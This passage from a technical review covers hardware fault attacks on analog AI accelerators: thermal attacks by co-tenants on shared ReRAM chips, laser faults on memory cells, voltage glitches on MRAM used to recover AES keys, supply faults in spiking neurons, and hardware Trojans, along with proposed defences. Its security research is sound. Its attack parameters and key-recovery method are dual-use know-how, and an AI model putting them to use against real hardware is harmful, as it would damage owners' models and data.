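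In this model, conductance depends only on the present temperature, so the fault lasts only while the attacker keeps the chip hot. An owner who checked the stored weights after the chip cooled would find nothing wrong, because the cells would have recovered.

### What the provider checks

Bommana and colleagues define four attack patterns, which differ in what the service provider can inspect.

| Pattern | Attacker's weights | Attacker's inputs | What the provider checks |
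|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | An ordinary network, unchanged | All at 255 | Weights |
| A1 | A custom network with ordinary-looking weights | High in every layer | Weights |
| A2 | All at 255 | Ordinary images | Inputs |
| A3 | All at 255 | All at 255 | Neither |

A0 is the easiest to carry out but has no measurable effect. The attacker controls only the inputs to the first layer, and the network's own weights determine the values in all later layers.

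A1 gets around this with a custom activation function, the function each layer applies to its sums. The custom function adds a constant to every output, so the next layer always receives high values. The weights follow the same bell curve as in an ordinary network, so a provider who checks only their distribution would see nothing unusual. But a provider with access to the weights could probably inspect the activation function too, and a large constant added in every layer should be fairly easy to notice.

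In A2, the provider screens inputs for synthetic or adversarial images but cannot see the model. The attacker therefore sends real photographs from CIFAR-10 to a network whose weights are all set to the maximum.

A3 assumes a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that hides a customer's data and model from the provider. Honest customers may want this privacy, so a provider can't simply drop it to stop the attack. However, the power used by the hidden weights is still visible, so a provider could notice a tenant whose tiles draw several times the usual amount.

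### The simulated attack

The victims were ResNet18, DenseNet40 and VGG8, three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each one, the researchers recorded the power each tile would draw and passed it to HotSpot, with the ambient temperature set to 300 K. They then used a modified version of PytorX, which simulates neural networks on crossbars, to adjust each tile's conductances for its temperature and measure the network's accuracy.

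The largest losses came from pattern A3 with the attacker in control of 80% of the tiles:

| Victim | Victim's tiles | Attacker's tiles | Temperature rise | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18 | 41 | 164 | More than 30 K | 93.14% | 54.57% |
| DenseNet40 | 68 | 272 | More than 50 K | 86.92% | 17.76% |
| VGG8 | 14 | 56 | 15 K | 85.90% | 81.61% |

DenseNet40 did little better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. When the attacker had 80% of the tiles, the weaker patterns A1 and A2 also lowered accuracy by more than 60% for DenseNet40 and more than 10% for ResNet18.

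These simulations calculate temperature from power and then accuracy from temperature, but temperature also affects power. In PHANTOM's model, a fully conducting cell uses a quarter less power at 350 K than at 300 K, so the attacker's tiles would produce less heat as they warmed up. Leakage current has the opposite effect. In the cache simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, hotter circuits leaked more power, which kept them hot. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger in an accelerator.

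It is also unclear how hot these chips get without an attacker. Bommana and colleagues found that on a flat chip, the victim's own heat did not reduce its accuracy. But in *RL-Guided Thermal-Aware Quantization for Efficient and Robust ReRAM CIM Systems*, An, Li and Zhou simulated an accelerator with a single user and found a large loss. The layers of an ordinary ResNet18 ran at roughly 330 to 370 K, and its accuracy was 88.44% without thermal effects but only 31.09% in the unprotected baseline. They simulated one-bit cells on a different chip, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays* (2022) also describes uneven heating during ordinary image classification and notes that most accelerator designs ignore the temperature sensitivity of their cells. If real chips run as hot as An and colleagues predict, manufacturers will have to solve much of the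 heat problem before selling the chips, and PHANTOM's targets would then be better protected.

### Tile count, layout and stacking

Bommana and colleagues attribute VGG8's small loss to the size of its chip. VGG8 needs only 14 tiles, so an attacker with 80% of the chip has 56 tiles to produce heat, compared with 164 when sharing a chip with ResNet18. They recommend keeping the whole system to around 100 to 150 tiles.

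The evidence for that limit is weak because the three victims are different networks, and VGG8 may tolerate heat better. Tests that varied the attacker's share of the chip from 10% to 90% don't resolve this either, because the victim's number of tiles stayed fixed and the chip grew with the attacker's share. In those tests, the losses became significant once the attacker had at least half the tiles. An attacker would therefore need to rent at least as much hardware as the victim, and four times as much for the worst results in the table.

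Placement can make up for a weaker attack. The researchers put the victim in a 2-by-2 block in the middle of the chip and surrounded it with attacking tiles. With two rings of these tiles, even A1 caused a significant loss of accuracy. An attacker might also do more damage next to the early layers of the victim's network, because when An and colleagues applied heat to one layer at a time, the later layers were more robust even though they ran hotter.

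In a stacked chip, heat from one layer must pass through another to reach the heat sink. The researchers simulated a two-layer stack with the victim on one layer and the attacker on the other. The victim usually lost less than 5% when it was next to the heat sink, although DenseNet40 lost more under A3. Losses were larger when the victim was on the layer farther from the heat sink. Even without an attacker, ResNet18 lost 3% in a stacked chip because of its own heat and that of an ordinary neighbouring workload.

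Hardware other than accelerators can also heat nearby ReRAM. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) cites a stacked design in which a digital processor in ordinary use raised the temperature of nearby ReRAM by up to 70.8 °C, which is more than PHANTOM's worst case.

### What the CAIRN chip measured

Bommana and colleagues checked their temperature model against measurements from CAIRN, a physical chip with a single 32-by-32 ReRAM crossbar. Short (2023) describes CAIRN in *Characterization and Optimization of ReRAM-based Analog Crossbar Arrays for Neuromorphic Computing* as a tool for studying memory cells. The cells sit on a separate base under the control circuits, so researchers can test different types of ReRAM without redesigning the whole chip.

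To measure how conductance changes with temperature, researchers programmed 100 cells to ten conductance levels and exposed them to temperatures from 173 to 400 K. No tenant ran a power-hungry network during the test, and CAIRN has no neighbouring tiles for such a network to heat. So far, researchers have shown only in simulation that another tenant's workload could heat the cells this much.

| | At 300 K | At 400 K | Change |
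|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ON conductance, PHANTOM's model | 20 units | 10 units | −50% |
| OFF conductance, PHANTOM's model | 1 unit | 1 unit | None |
| ON/OFF ratio, PHANTOM's model | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| ON conductance, CAIRN | 190 nS | 150 nS | −21% |
| OFF conductance, CAIRN | 15 nS | 20 nS | +33% |
| ON/OFF ratio, CAIRN | 12.6 | 7.5 | −40% |

The measured ON conductance fell by less than half as much as Bommana and colleagues predicted, and the OFF conductance rose, although their model predicted no change. They say the 40% fall in the measured ON/OFF ratio closely matches the model, but a column adds up conductances, and the ratio has no direct effect on the sum.

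These differences change an attack's effect. In a column of 128 cells with all rows on, each ON cell on CAIRN loses 40 nanosiemens and each OFF cell gains 5. If about one cell in nine is ON, the gains and losses cancel and the column's sum hardly changes. With more ON cells the sum is too low, and with fewer it is too high. PHANTOM's model can only make it too low. The simulated accuracy losses are therefore probably too high for cells like CAIRN's, although the simulation omits an error that a network with mostly OFF cells would have.

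Measurements on hafnium-oxide cells vary as well. PHANTOM takes its starting ratio and linear model partly from Walczyk, Walczyk and colleagues (2011), *Impact of temperature on the resistive switching behavior of embedded HfO2-based RRAM*. They found that the OFF current increases with temperature, while the ON current behaves like that of a weak metal. A later paper, *Influences of the Temperature on the Electrical Properties*, summarises their result as a greatly reduced ratio between the two states. Grossi, Zambelli and Olivo (2017), in *Impact of temperature on conduction mechanisms and switching parameters*, tested 1T1R cells from −40 to 150 °C. Their OFF state did not depend on temperature, which agrees with PHANTOM's assumption, but the ratio decreased only slightly.

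Heat may instead raise conductance in some memristors. HotReRAM models this effect using data from another type of memristor. Heat from another user's workload could still spoil the results in such a chip, but the sums would be too high. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* lists phase-change and magnetic memory as vulnerable to heat too.

### Restoring important weights digitally

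Ordinary error-correcting codes don't suit analog crossbars. *CIM-SECDED* presents a ReRAM circuit with a code that works however many rows the chip reads at once, but the code can correct only single errors and detect double ones, while heat shifts many cells together.

Bommana and colleagues instead propose moving the most important weights out of the analog calculation. They set those weights' cells to the lowest conductance, which changes least in their model. A digital circuit called an error compensation unit adds the missing amount to the ADC's output. Engineers developed such units for stuck-at faults, and this defence treats each protected weight as if its cells were stuck at that lowest conductance.

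Suppose a column has weights of 150, 40, 90 and 200 and, for simplicity, that each weight occupies one cell. With input bits of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the correct sum is $150+40+200=390$. The defence sets the weights of 150 and 200 to zero in the crossbar and stores both numbers in digital memory, so the crossbar produces 40. Both protected rows have an input of 1, so the compensation unit adds 350, which brings the sum back to 390. If heat removes 10% of each analog value, the unprotected column gives 351, while the protected one gives $36+350=386$.

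#### Choosing the weights

The unit has room for only some of the weights, so the defence picks those whose errors would harm the network most. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where a small change in any weight has almost no first-order effect. The damage from weight errors $\delta_i$ then depends on the second derivatives of the loss, which form a table called the Hessian, $H$:

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

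If heat removes the same fraction $f$ of every weight, then $\delta_i=-f w_i$. Keeping only the terms where $i=j$ leaves $\tfrac12 f^2\sum_i H_{ii}w_i^2$, so each weight gets the score

$$S_i=H_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

A weight of 100 with a second derivative of 0.2 scores 2,000, while a weight of 20 with a second derivative of 10 scores 4,000, so the defence protects the smaller weight first. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but the score uses only the diagonal. The researchers estimate the diagonal with Hutchinson's method, which multiplies the Hessian by random vectors without forming the full matrix. This is needed only once, after training.

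Bommana and colleagues cite earlier work to justify ignoring the terms where $i\neq j$. That approximation is more reasonable for random, independent errors than for heat, which shifts the weights in a tile together. The score may therefore miss groups of weights whose shifts do little harm individually but a lot together.

#### Costs and failures

The compensation unit adds 12.2% to the chip's area and 10.2% to its power, according to the earlier study that introduced it. It adds no delay because it runs alongside the converter at the same speed, handling one column per step. In ISAAC, that speed is 128 times the crossbar's. In PHANTOM's simulations, the defence usually increased energy use by about 6%. The increase is larger when a chip copies a small layer into idle crossbars to process several parts of an image at once, because the unit has to correct every copy.

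Each tile can protect up to 10% of its cells. Bommana and colleagues based this limit on error correction in ordinary memory chips, so the right figure for an in-memory accelerator could be different. Important weights also cluster in certain tiles, so some tiles can have more of them than they can protect while others have unused capacity. Protecting up to 30% of the weights in layers with unused capacity raised DenseNet40's accuracy from 83.28% to 85.33% when the attacker had half the tiles and used A3, and it took only 0.5% more energy.

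In most cases, the defence brought accuracy back to within 1% or 2% of normal. For ResNet18 under the strongest attack, it brought accuracy to within 5% of normal. It failed for DenseNet40 when the attacker had 80% of the tiles. On CIFAR-100, it recovered accuracy when the attacker had half the tiles or fewer, or surrounded the victim. It worked less well when the attacker had 80% of the tiles, or when the victim was away from the heat sink in a stacked chip.

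The defence also depends on low-conductance cells staying stable. On CAIRN, the lowest conductance rose by a third between 300 and 400 K. If the simulation had included this rise, the protected cells would have added a small error. The compensation unit would not have corrected it, because it uses numbers stored before the attack.

An alternative is to train the network to use fewer high-conductance cells. Bommana and colleagues reject this because it takes extra training and departs from the weight distributions that normally give high accuracy. An and colleagues tried it and raised the accuracy of their overheated ResNet18 from 31.09% to 51.80%. They then used an algorithm to set how many bits each layer uses, and the complete method lowered peak temperatures by up to 10.2%. *ThRIve* (2026) seeks heat tolerance through low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to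 an existing network. Monga, Singh and colleagues propose compensating for temperature automatically in *TRIM*. These methods could help a victim tolerate heat from any source, but none stops another tenant from producing it.

### Temperature alarms and tenant placement

For attacks that the compensation unit can't handle, Bommana and colleagues propose placing temperature sensors across the chip and raising an alarm when the temperature rises by 25 K. In their model, that rise corresponds to a 12.5% loss of ON conductance and is roughly the largest the unit can recover from. A lower threshold could wrongly flag honest customers. The simulated attack on DenseNet40 raised the temperature by more than 50 K, so the sensors would easily detect it.

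The 25 K threshold may still be too low for some chips. Layers in the simulation by An and colleagues reached 30 to 70 K above PHANTOM's starting point of 300 K without any attack. Chakraborty and colleagues found that temperatures in a ReRAM cache varied by more than 40 K over time while ordinary programs ran. A cache heats up partly because programs keep writing to it, so an accelerator's temperature might vary less. Even so, a provider would need to measure a chip's normal temperatures before choosing a threshold. Comparing the power each tenant draws would also help, because a sensor in the victim's tile can't identify the source of the heat.

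Providers can also reduce the risk when they assign tiles. Bommana and colleagues advise against surrounding one tenant with others, and their results suggest keeping any single tenant below half of the chip. Someone with several accounts could get around a per-customer limit, so the provider would need to consider how much power neighbouring tiles use together. In a stacked chip, the layer nearest the heat sink is the safest place for a sensitive model. Existing methods that move busy layers to cooler areas might help too, but their designers assumed a single user whose work produces all the heat.

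### Whether anyone rents out such chips

PHANTOM requires a service that runs several customers' models on one analog accelerator. Bommana and colleagues support this assumption with a 2024 research proposal for sharing in-memory accelerators and with work on conventional accelerators and cloud FPGAs. They do not name a commercial service that shares analog chips, so their paper does not show whether PHANTOM has any targets today.

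The attack might not need a cloud service, though. A phone or a car could run models from different suppliers on the same accelerator, and one malicious or badly designed model could overheat the hardware running the others. The chip would probably be much smaller than the ones in the simulations, which should limit the damage, according to PHANTOM's results. But it would also have less cooling than a server, and its surroundings would be warmer than the 300 K that the simulations assume.

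## Laser light and voltage glitches on a chip in the attacker's hands

An attacker who has the chip in hand can aim a laser at the cells or cause a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the supply voltage, without needing a shared service. Attackers have long used both methods against ordinary digital chips. Researchers have studied them on the memories and circuits of analog accelerators by simulating laser faults in a crossbar and supply faults in analog neurons, firing real lasers at ReRAM cells, and glitching a real MRAM chip. None of these experiments involved attacking a physical accelerator while it ran a neural network.

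### How light in silicon becomes current

Silicon absorbs light with a wavelength below about 1,100 nanometres. Each absorbed photon frees an electron and leaves behind a positively charged gap, called a hole. The two usually recombine soon afterwards, but the junctions inside a transistor have an electric field that pulls electrons one way and holes the other. As in a solar cell, this produces a photocurrent for as long as the light stays on. In a 1T1R crossbar, every memory cell has its own transistor, so a laser can add current to a column beyond what the inputs and weights produce.

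Rahman and Burleson simulated this effect in a 1T1R crossbar of 256 rows and 128 columns, with 45-nanometre transistors and realistic wiring. They injected a chosen current at one cell and recorded how much the column's output changed. Because they did not simulate the light itself, the results don't show how powerful a laser would have to be.

Their attacker can measure the column currents but cannot see or choose the inputs. A defence such as a keyed permutation of the rows may protect the inputs. The attacker may aim either to learn the weights with small currents or to change them with large ones.

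### Small currents that reveal a cell's resistance

For the first aim, Rahman and Burleson treated the cells as plain resistors of 5 to 20 kilohms and injected 10 to 40 microamperes. The output change grew in a straight line with the injected current, and the steepness of the line depended on the cell's resistance. They fitted a formula to the results, with resistance in kilohms:

$$R = 1.501 \times \text{slope} - 1.47$$

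The table below shows the output changes from their paper and the slope, calculated from the smallest and largest currents by dividing the injected current by the output change.

| Actual resistance | Output change at 10 µA | Output change at 40 µA | Slope | Resistance from the formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 kΩ | 2.29 µA | 9.25 µA | 4.31 | 5.00 kΩ |
| 10 kΩ | 1.28 µA | 5.21 µA | 7.63 | 9.99 kΩ |
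| 12 kΩ | 1.09 µA | 4.43 µA | 8.98 | 12.01 kΩ |
| 15 kΩ | 0.89 µA | 3.62 µA | 10.99 | 15.02 kΩ |
| 20 kΩ | 0.68 µA | 2.78 µA | 14.29 | 19.97 kΩ |

The formula fits very well, but only with the slope defined this way. If the slope were output change divided by injected current, a 5-kilohm cell would have a slope of 0.23, and the formula would put its resistance at about −1.1 kilohms. Rahman and Burleson also write that cells with higher resistance cause larger output shifts, but their own figures show the opposite. An injected current of 40 microamperes shifts the output by 9.25 microamperes at 5 kilohms and by only 2.78 microamperes at 20 kilohms.

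The figures make physical sense. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the injected current that reaches the output:

$$\frac{\Delta I}{I_{\text{injected}}} = \frac{1.501}{R+1.47}$$

This is almost exactly the rule for a current that splits between two paths, one through the memory cell and the other through a resistance of about 1.5 kilohms, possibly the access transistor. As the cell's resistance rises, more current takes the other path and less reaches the column's output.

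Rahman and Burleson tested the formula on a 17-kilohm cell, a value they had not used to fit it. With two injected currents the estimate was 17.4 kilohms, and with more currents it was 16.94, an error of 0.35%. The paper's headline accuracy of 99.7% appears to come from a 10-kilohm cell, an easier test because the fit already included that resistance. Currents outside the fitted range raised the error for that cell to 5.75%.

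An attacker with a real chip would find this much harder. The column currents normally stay inside the chip, and only the ADC's output leaves the array. Suppose all 256 rows carry 0.2 volts and the average cell resistance is 10 kilohms. The column then carries about 5.1 milliamperes, and an 8-bit ADC covering this range has steps of 20 microamperes. The largest shift in the table is less than half a step. The ADC's output would often stay the same, and a change of one step would reveal little about the size of the shift. The attacker would also need the inputs to stay constant between measurements, or the difference would include the effect of the new inputs.

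Another problem is the width of the laser spot. Rahman and Burleson accept that an attacker cannot pick out a single nanoscale memristor, and they assume a spot 1 to 50 micrometres wide. If each cell were half a micrometre across, the smallest spot would cover about three cells and the largest nearly 8,000, with up to 100 in the same column. The column's current would show only the sum of the effects on those cells. Rahman and Burleson propose moving the spot in overlapping steps and comparing the results, but the figures in their table come from injecting current into one cell at a time.

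### Large currents that change it

For the second aim, Rahman and Burleson needed a model in which current can alter the cell, so they used TEAM, a memristor model whose internal state starts to change once the current passes a threshold. A current of 10 microamperes had almost no effect, while currents between 100 microamperes and 1.2 milliamperes pushed the cell towards its high-resistance state. At 1.2 milliamperes, the resistance rose from 138 to 336 ohms and stayed there after the current ended. This is a 59% loss of conductance, so the cell's contribution to its column would fall by more than half.

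This result doesn't apply to the cells in the first experiment. Their resistance was at least 36 times higher, and the largest current injected into any of them, 100 microamperes, was 12 times lower. Driving 1.2 milliamperes through 138 ohms takes 0.17 volts, but driving it through 5 kilohms would take 6 volts. Circuits with 45-nanometre transistors usually run at about 1 volt, and a photocurrent cannot push a cell's voltage far beyond the supply. The two experiments therefore don't show that one laser could read a chip's weights and then rewrite them. Rahman and Burleson also didn't run a neural network on the altered crossbar, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

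### What real lasers did to ReRAM cells

Experiments on physical cells have mostly lowered the resistance instead. In *Thermal Laser Attack and High Temperature Heating on HfO2-based OxRAM Cells*, Krakovinsky, Bocquet and colleagues (2017) fired 50-nanosecond laser pulses at 14 hafnium-oxide cells in the high-resistance state. Resistance fell in all 14, and five switched fully to the low-resistance state.

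The laser switched the cells by heating them. The researchers used a layout that kept the cells' transistors outside the 5-micrometre laser spot. According to their calculations, the metal above the oxide absorbed practically all the light, so no photocurrent could have switched the cells. In their earlier work on cells without transistors, they estimated that the oxide briefly reached 610 K (337 °C). To check whether heat alone was enough, they baked similar cells in an oven. At 570 K, nothing happened for about 20 minutes, and then every high-resistance cell switched.

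Such heat would do a lot of damage in an analog accelerator that stores small weights as low conductances, because most cells are then in or near the high-resistance state and the laser would turn small weights into large ones. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* also cites a study in which high-resistance cells were far more vulnerable to transient faults than low-resistance ones. Krakovinsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker with precise control of the pulse could leave a cell at any resistance below its starting value, and any such shift would change an analog sum.

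Four of the five switched cells could not return to high resistance at the chip's normal settings. When a chip writes a low-resistance state, it limits the current, which determines how thick the conducting filament becomes. The laser had made thicker filaments than a normal write does, and the chip's erase current was too weak to break them. All four cells recovered when the researchers raised the voltage on the transistor's gate, which lets more current through. As a defence, Krakovinsky and colleagues recommend a low current limit, so that a cell altered by a laser fails to erase and reveals the attack. This only works if the chip tries to erase the cell, and an accelerator that loads its weights once might run for years without doing so. The researchers also admit that an attacker who can set the final resistance precisely could avoid making such thick filaments.

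Other laboratories have had different results. Arumí, Manich and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Laser Attacks on the Switching Behavior of RRAM Devices*, tested cells without transistors, varying the laser's power, spot size and pulse length. None of the pulses caused a fault. They then kept the laser on continuously while switching a cell back and forth. The cell worked normally for more than 30 cycles and then burned out.

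Arumí and colleagues compare these results with earlier experiments, which also disagree. In one, cells with transistors switched because the transistor collected charge from the light, while cells without transistors were unaffected. In another, the memory array withstood the laser, but errors appeared when it hit the surrounding circuits. *Sensitivity of HfO2-based RRAM Cells to Laser Irradiation* (2021) reports precisely located faults in cells with transistors and finds that filler metal above the cells affected the attack's success. The outcome seems to depend heavily on which parts of the chip the light reaches and how much metal is in the way. An attacker would have to experiment on copies of the same chip, and a manufacturer can't assume that a result from one design applies to another.

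### Why a glitch during a write persists

A laser attack requires an exposed chip and expensive equipment, while a voltage glitch requires only access to the power supply. How long the glitch's effect lasts depends on what the chip is doing when the supply drops. A drop during a memory read may make the output wrong once without changing the stored value, but a drop during a write can leave the wrong value in the cell.

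An MRAM cell has two magnetic layers: a fixed layer, whose orientation stays the same, and a free layer, which can flip. To write a bit, the chip sends a current through both layers, and the current exerts a torque on the free layer. If the torque is too weak or too brief, the free layer settles back into its old orientation. A drop in supply voltage during the write weakens the current and can stop the flip. The old orientation is as stable as the new one, so the cell holds the wrong bit, even without power, until the chip writes to it again.

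If glitches cause errors only by preventing bits from flipping, they can only affect bits whose new value differs from the old one. Reloading the same model into an MRAM array would then be safe, but an update could leave parts of the previous model behind.

### The measurements on an MRAM chip

Sapui tested the attack on a commercial MRAM chip connected to an FPGA board. The conference paper *When Faults Don't Vanish* (Sapui, Pal and Tahoori, 2026) describes the same work. The attack lowered the supply voltage by 0.35 to 0.7 volts for 10 to 80 nanoseconds. Faults occurred only when the drop overlapped a window of about 40 to 60 nanoseconds within the write.

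| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest fault rate when writing a 1 over a 0 | 55–70% |
| Highest fault rate when writing a 0 over a 1 | 20–35% |
| Successful fault campaigns that left a persistent fault | 42 of 50 |
| Usual damage | 1–3 bits in one byte |
| Campaigns that damaged several adjacent bytes | About 6% |

A fault counted as persistent if it appeared identically in 100 consecutive reads, survived at least five power cycles and disappeared after a clean write. All 50 campaigns in the table had already caused some fault, so 42 out of 50 is not the chance that a new attack will work.

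Sapui also made the attack easier by separating the memory's power supply from the rest of the board, so that the glitches would not crash the processor. The processor's own supply moved by less than 20 millivolts. On a product where the memory and processor share a supply, the same glitch might restart the whole device.

#### Recovering an encryption key

The MRAM held all the round keys for AES, a widely used encryption standard that derives them from a main key. Sapui acknowledges that a well-protected design might keep the round keys in volatile memory on the main chip.

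The attacker encrypts the same messages before and after the fault to collect pairs of correct and faulty ciphertexts (encrypted messages). For each possible value of a key byte, the attacker works backwards through the last step of the encryption. Because the fault in memory never changes, the right value gives the same difference for every pair, while the differences for wrong values vary.

In theory, two or three pairs are enough to identify a byte. On the real hardware, 12 pairs identified a byte correctly about 95% of the time, and 17 did so almost always. At 95% per byte, the chance of getting all 16 bytes of an AES-128 key right would be only $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. A persistent fault has to succeed only once, but with volatile memory the attacker has to repeat the fault for every faulty ciphertext, which according to Sapui often takes thousands of precisely timed attempts.

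Sapui reports that the same 12 to 17 pairs recover the whole key. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis's equations, in which a fault in one byte of the second-to-last round key alters only one byte of the ciphertext. Such a fault reveals only one of the 16 bytes of the last round key. The attacker would presumably need faults in other positions to recover the rest, so the reported number of pairs understates the work.

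### From encryption keys to stored weights

The same physical fault should also affect stored neural network weights, because an MRAM cell behaves the same way whether its bit belongs to a key or to a weight. The network would then use the corrupted weight in every later query. The key recovery method doesn't apply to neural networks, because it relies on the mathematics of AES.

The damage also differs greatly, because a neural network may tolerate a single wrong bit that would spoil every encryption. How much a weight changes depends on which of its bits flips. Sapui could target a particular byte but does not report choosing the bit. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated a 39-point loss of accuracy that involved about 160 weights in the last layer, so an attacker who damaged one byte per glitch would need about 160 successful glitches to match it.

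An attacker might instead glitch the supply repeatedly while a whole model loads. Writing a 1 over a 0 fails more often than the reverse, so more bits would wrongly stay at 0 than at 1. Weights stored as unsigned numbers would then mostly come out too low, and their errors would add up along a column, which could make the damage worse. Nobody has tested this on a network.

Analog ReRAM arrays may resist this attack better than digital MRAM. Many ReRAM arrays already use write-verify to program their cells accurately. If a glitch spoiled one write, the chip would detect the error on the next read and correct it. The attacker would also have to disturb the final read to make the chip accept a wrong value.

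Sapui describes two further risks for AI hardware. Many devices store their model encrypted and need a key to load it. If that key is in MRAM, the attack on AES applies almost directly, and the attacker could steal the model. An attacker could also use power measurements to find out when the device writes its most important data, and time the glitch to coincide with that write. The thesis infers both risks from the AES experiment and doesn't test them. In a separate experiment, a voltage attack caused targeted misclassifications in a classifier running on an FPGA, but that classifier was digital and the experiment didn't involve MRAM.

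A voltage glitch may not require outside equipment. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* describes work by Khan and Ghosh in which MRAM's own high write currents pull down the supply voltage nearby and cause errors. The current depends on the data, so a co-tenant who can write chosen patterns to a shared memory could influence the size of the drop, which would make this a possible attack for them also.

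### Checking writes and watching the supply

Sapui proposes several defences for MRAM but reports no tests of them.

The most direct defense is write verification, in which the chip reads each value back immediately and rewrites it if it is wrong. This would catch the persistent faults in the experiment, because they appear in every read. It adds one read per write, which is little overhead for an accelerator that rarely changes its weights. It can't detect faults that arise later, such as those from a laser, unless the chip repeats the check.

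Sapui also suggests keeping two copies of each key, one of them combined with a random mask, so that the chip can detect an error when the copies no longer match. An error-correcting code takes less space, but the simplest common type corrects one wrong bit and detects two, and these glitches sometimes flipped three. Duplicating every weight in a neural network would double the memory needed. The second copy could be kept in cheaper storage outside the array, but the chip would still have to read the array to compare them.

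The chip could also monitor its supply voltage. Sapui suggests an on-chip sensor such as a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose speed changes with the voltage. The chip would start a write only after the voltage had been stable for a set time. That check would miss many of the glitches in the experiment, because the sensitive window came after the write had started. To catch those, the sensor would have to keep measuring until the write finished, and the chip would have to repeat any write during which the voltage dropped.

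The last proposal is to shift each write randomly by up to 80 to 100 nanoseconds in either direction, so that a glitch at a fixed time often misses the sensitive window. Sapui's expectation that this would cut the fault rate from over 50% to nearly zero seems too optimistic. If the shifts are spread evenly over 160 to 200 nanoseconds and the window is 40 to 60 nanoseconds wide, the glitch still falls inside it 20% to 38% of the time. Multiplying by the highest measured fault rates gives a success rate of 11% to 26%. An attacker who could trigger the same write repeatedly would need about four to nine attempts on average. Random timing would therefore work best together with verification, which would catch the attempts that succeed.

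### Supply faults in analog spiking neurons

The supply voltage also affects circuits that store no weights. Spiking neural networks communicate through brief pulses, called spikes, and often use analog circuits as neurons. As Sorrentino and colleagues explain, memristor crossbars can hold the weights of such a network. Each neuron collects charge from incoming spikes on a capacitor. When the capacitor's voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike of its own and resets. With a steady input current $I$, a capacitance $C$ and a threshold $V_{\text{thr}}$, the time to the next spike is roughly

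$$t = \frac{C\,V_{\text{thr}}}{I}$$

Both $I$ and $V_{\text{thr}}$ can depend on the supply voltage. In *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, Nagarajan, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated two common neuron circuits that run at 1 volt. When they lowered the supply to 0.8 volts, the circuit that drives the neurons delivered 32% less current, which delays spikes. The neurons' thresholds also fell by about 18%, which makes the neurons spike sooner. Raising the supply to 1.2 volts had the opposite effects.

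They then simulated a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. It has 100 excitatory neurons, which respond to the image, and 100 inhibitory neurons. Each inhibitory neuron receives spikes from one excitatory neuron and suppresses all the other excitatory neurons, so that different neurons learn different digits. Without an attack, the network was 75.92% accurate after training on 1,000 images.

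Nagarajan and colleagues report the losses as percentages of that baseline. The 85.65% loss in the paper's abstract therefore leaves an accuracy of about 11%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The table lists the remaining accuracy for all five attacks, calculated in the same way.

| What the attacker disturbs | Largest loss, relative to the baseline | Accuracy left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input current only | 1.5% | About 75% |
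| Thresholds of the excitatory neurons | 7.32% | About 70% |
| Thresholds of the inhibitory neurons | 84.52% | About 12% |
| Thresholds of both groups | 85.65% | About 11% |
| Supply of the whole chip | 84.93% | About 11% |

For the first four attacks, the attacker needs a laser or similar tool that can change the voltage in one part of the chip, and must know where each part is. The last requires only control of the external power supply and does almost as much damage as the worst of the others, so targeting a specific part gains the attacker very little in this network.

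Nagarajan and colleagues say the inhibitory neurons matter because they sit just before the output, where no later layer can correct their errors. Another possible reason is that inhibitory neurons with a low threshold fire too easily and silence the neurons that should be learning. Spike timing alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In the formula above, a lower current and a lower threshold partly cancel, yet the network still failed when the whole supply changed.

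These faults act while the network is learning and appear to last for the whole training run. The experiment therefore covers a sustained voltage change on a chip that trains itself, and is little evidence about a nanosecond glitch or a network trained elsewhere. It also omits the supply's effect on stored weights. However, a network trained under the wrong voltage would probably keep its badly learned weights after the supply returned to normal.

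#### Making the neurons less sensitive

Most of the proposed defences keep the input current or the threshold from changing with the supply voltage. A redesigned driver delivers a constant input current and uses 3% more power, though the input current was not the main weakness. The chip can take its threshold from a bandgap reference, a circuit whose output voltage hardly changes with supply voltage or temperature. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a bandgap circuit whose output varies by only 0.56% and expect it to remove almost all of the loss. They quote that figure for supplies between 0.85 and 1 volt, but their attacks range from 0.8 to 1.2 volts, so the protection at the extremes is less certain. The circuit adds 65% to the area of their 200-neuron design, but a larger chip could share one among many more neurons.

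In one of the two circuits, the threshold depends on the size of a transistor. Enlarging that transistor cut the threshold shift at 0.8 volts from about 18% to 5.23% and the loss of accuracy from 85.65% to 3.49%, but increased power use by 25%. Replacing part of the same circuit with a comparator and a stable reference voltage uses 11% more power and should make the threshold independent of the supply voltage.

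Nagarajan and colleagues also propose detecting attacks by adding a dummy neuron with a constant input to each layer. The neuron should produce the same number of spikes in every sampling period, and the chip raises an alarm if the count changes by 10% or more. The dummy neurons add about 1% to the area and power, but they detect only local changes in voltage, so they don't protect against an attacker who changes the supply voltage of the whole chip. Each count takes 100 milliseconds, over a million times longer than the glitches that corrupted the MRAM, so a single short glitch would barely change the count.

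## Hardware Trojans inserted during design or manufacture

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that an attacker adds to a chip during design or manufacture, so the attacker needs no laser or glitch generator to disturb the chip later. It has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular pattern of pixels in an input image. It then turns on the payload, which does the harm, for example by diverting a current. The payload is otherwise idle, so the chip behaves normally in tests.

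Few companies can afford to make a chip entirely by themselves. Conference slides by Wu and colleagues put the cost of a complete factory at $20 billion in 2020. The work is therefore split among many parties. A supplier could hide a Trojan in a ready-made circuit block or in the design software. An engineer on the design team could write one into the code that describes the circuit, although colleagues might notice it when they verify the design. Someone with access to the finished layout could place extra transistors in its empty spaces, and a factory could alter the masks that print the circuit. The factory would first have to work out which wires to tap, which Wu and colleagues consider feasible based on earlier research. Counterfeit chips are another route, according to Lillis and colleagues.

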